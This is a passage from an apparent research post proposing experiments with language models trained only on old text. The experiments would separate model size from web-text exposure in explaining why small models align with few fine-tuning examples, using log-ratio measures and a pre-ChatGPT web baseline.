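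Separating size from mixture requires at least two sizes of model, each trained on both old and web text. With the same 90% threshold as before, let $n(N, m)$ be the data requirement of a model with $N$ parameters and pretraining mixture $m$. Then the two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{mixture}} = \log \frac{n(N, \text{old})}{n(N, \text{web})}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{size}} = \log \frac{n(N_{\text{small}}, m)}{n(N_{\text{large}}, m)}$$

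If $\Delta_{\text{size}}$ were large for models trained on old text but close to zero for those trained on the web, assistant-like web text would be a plausible explanation for why small models can be aligned with few examples. If it were equally large for both, size would matter with or without that text. The judge would also have to avoid rewarding modern phrasing.

Levine and colleagues already have pairs of models at several levels of compute from their Python test, so much of the expensive work may be done. Very small vintage models are also cheap. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) reports spending about $80 on a project that produced a 340-million-parameter model. But a model that small may be too weak to give useful results. Mr. Chatterbox, a model of the same size trained on Victorian books, answered none of Luo and colleagues' history questions correctly.

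A failure would be more informative in a stronger vintage model. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model intended to match GPT-3 and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. TypewriterLM also has a later release with a 1938 cutoff and an instruction-tuned version, as croqaz notes in *TypeWriter 7B GGUF*.

Even a perfect comparison of talkie with its web twin would not isolate the effect of chatbot text, because the twin also learned from forums, how-to pages and a century of knowledge that talkie lacks. A third model, trained on the same number of tokens from web pages collected before ChatGPT's release, would help separate these influences. If it needed about as few examples as the web twin, ordinary human writing on the web would be enough to explain most of the twin's advantage.
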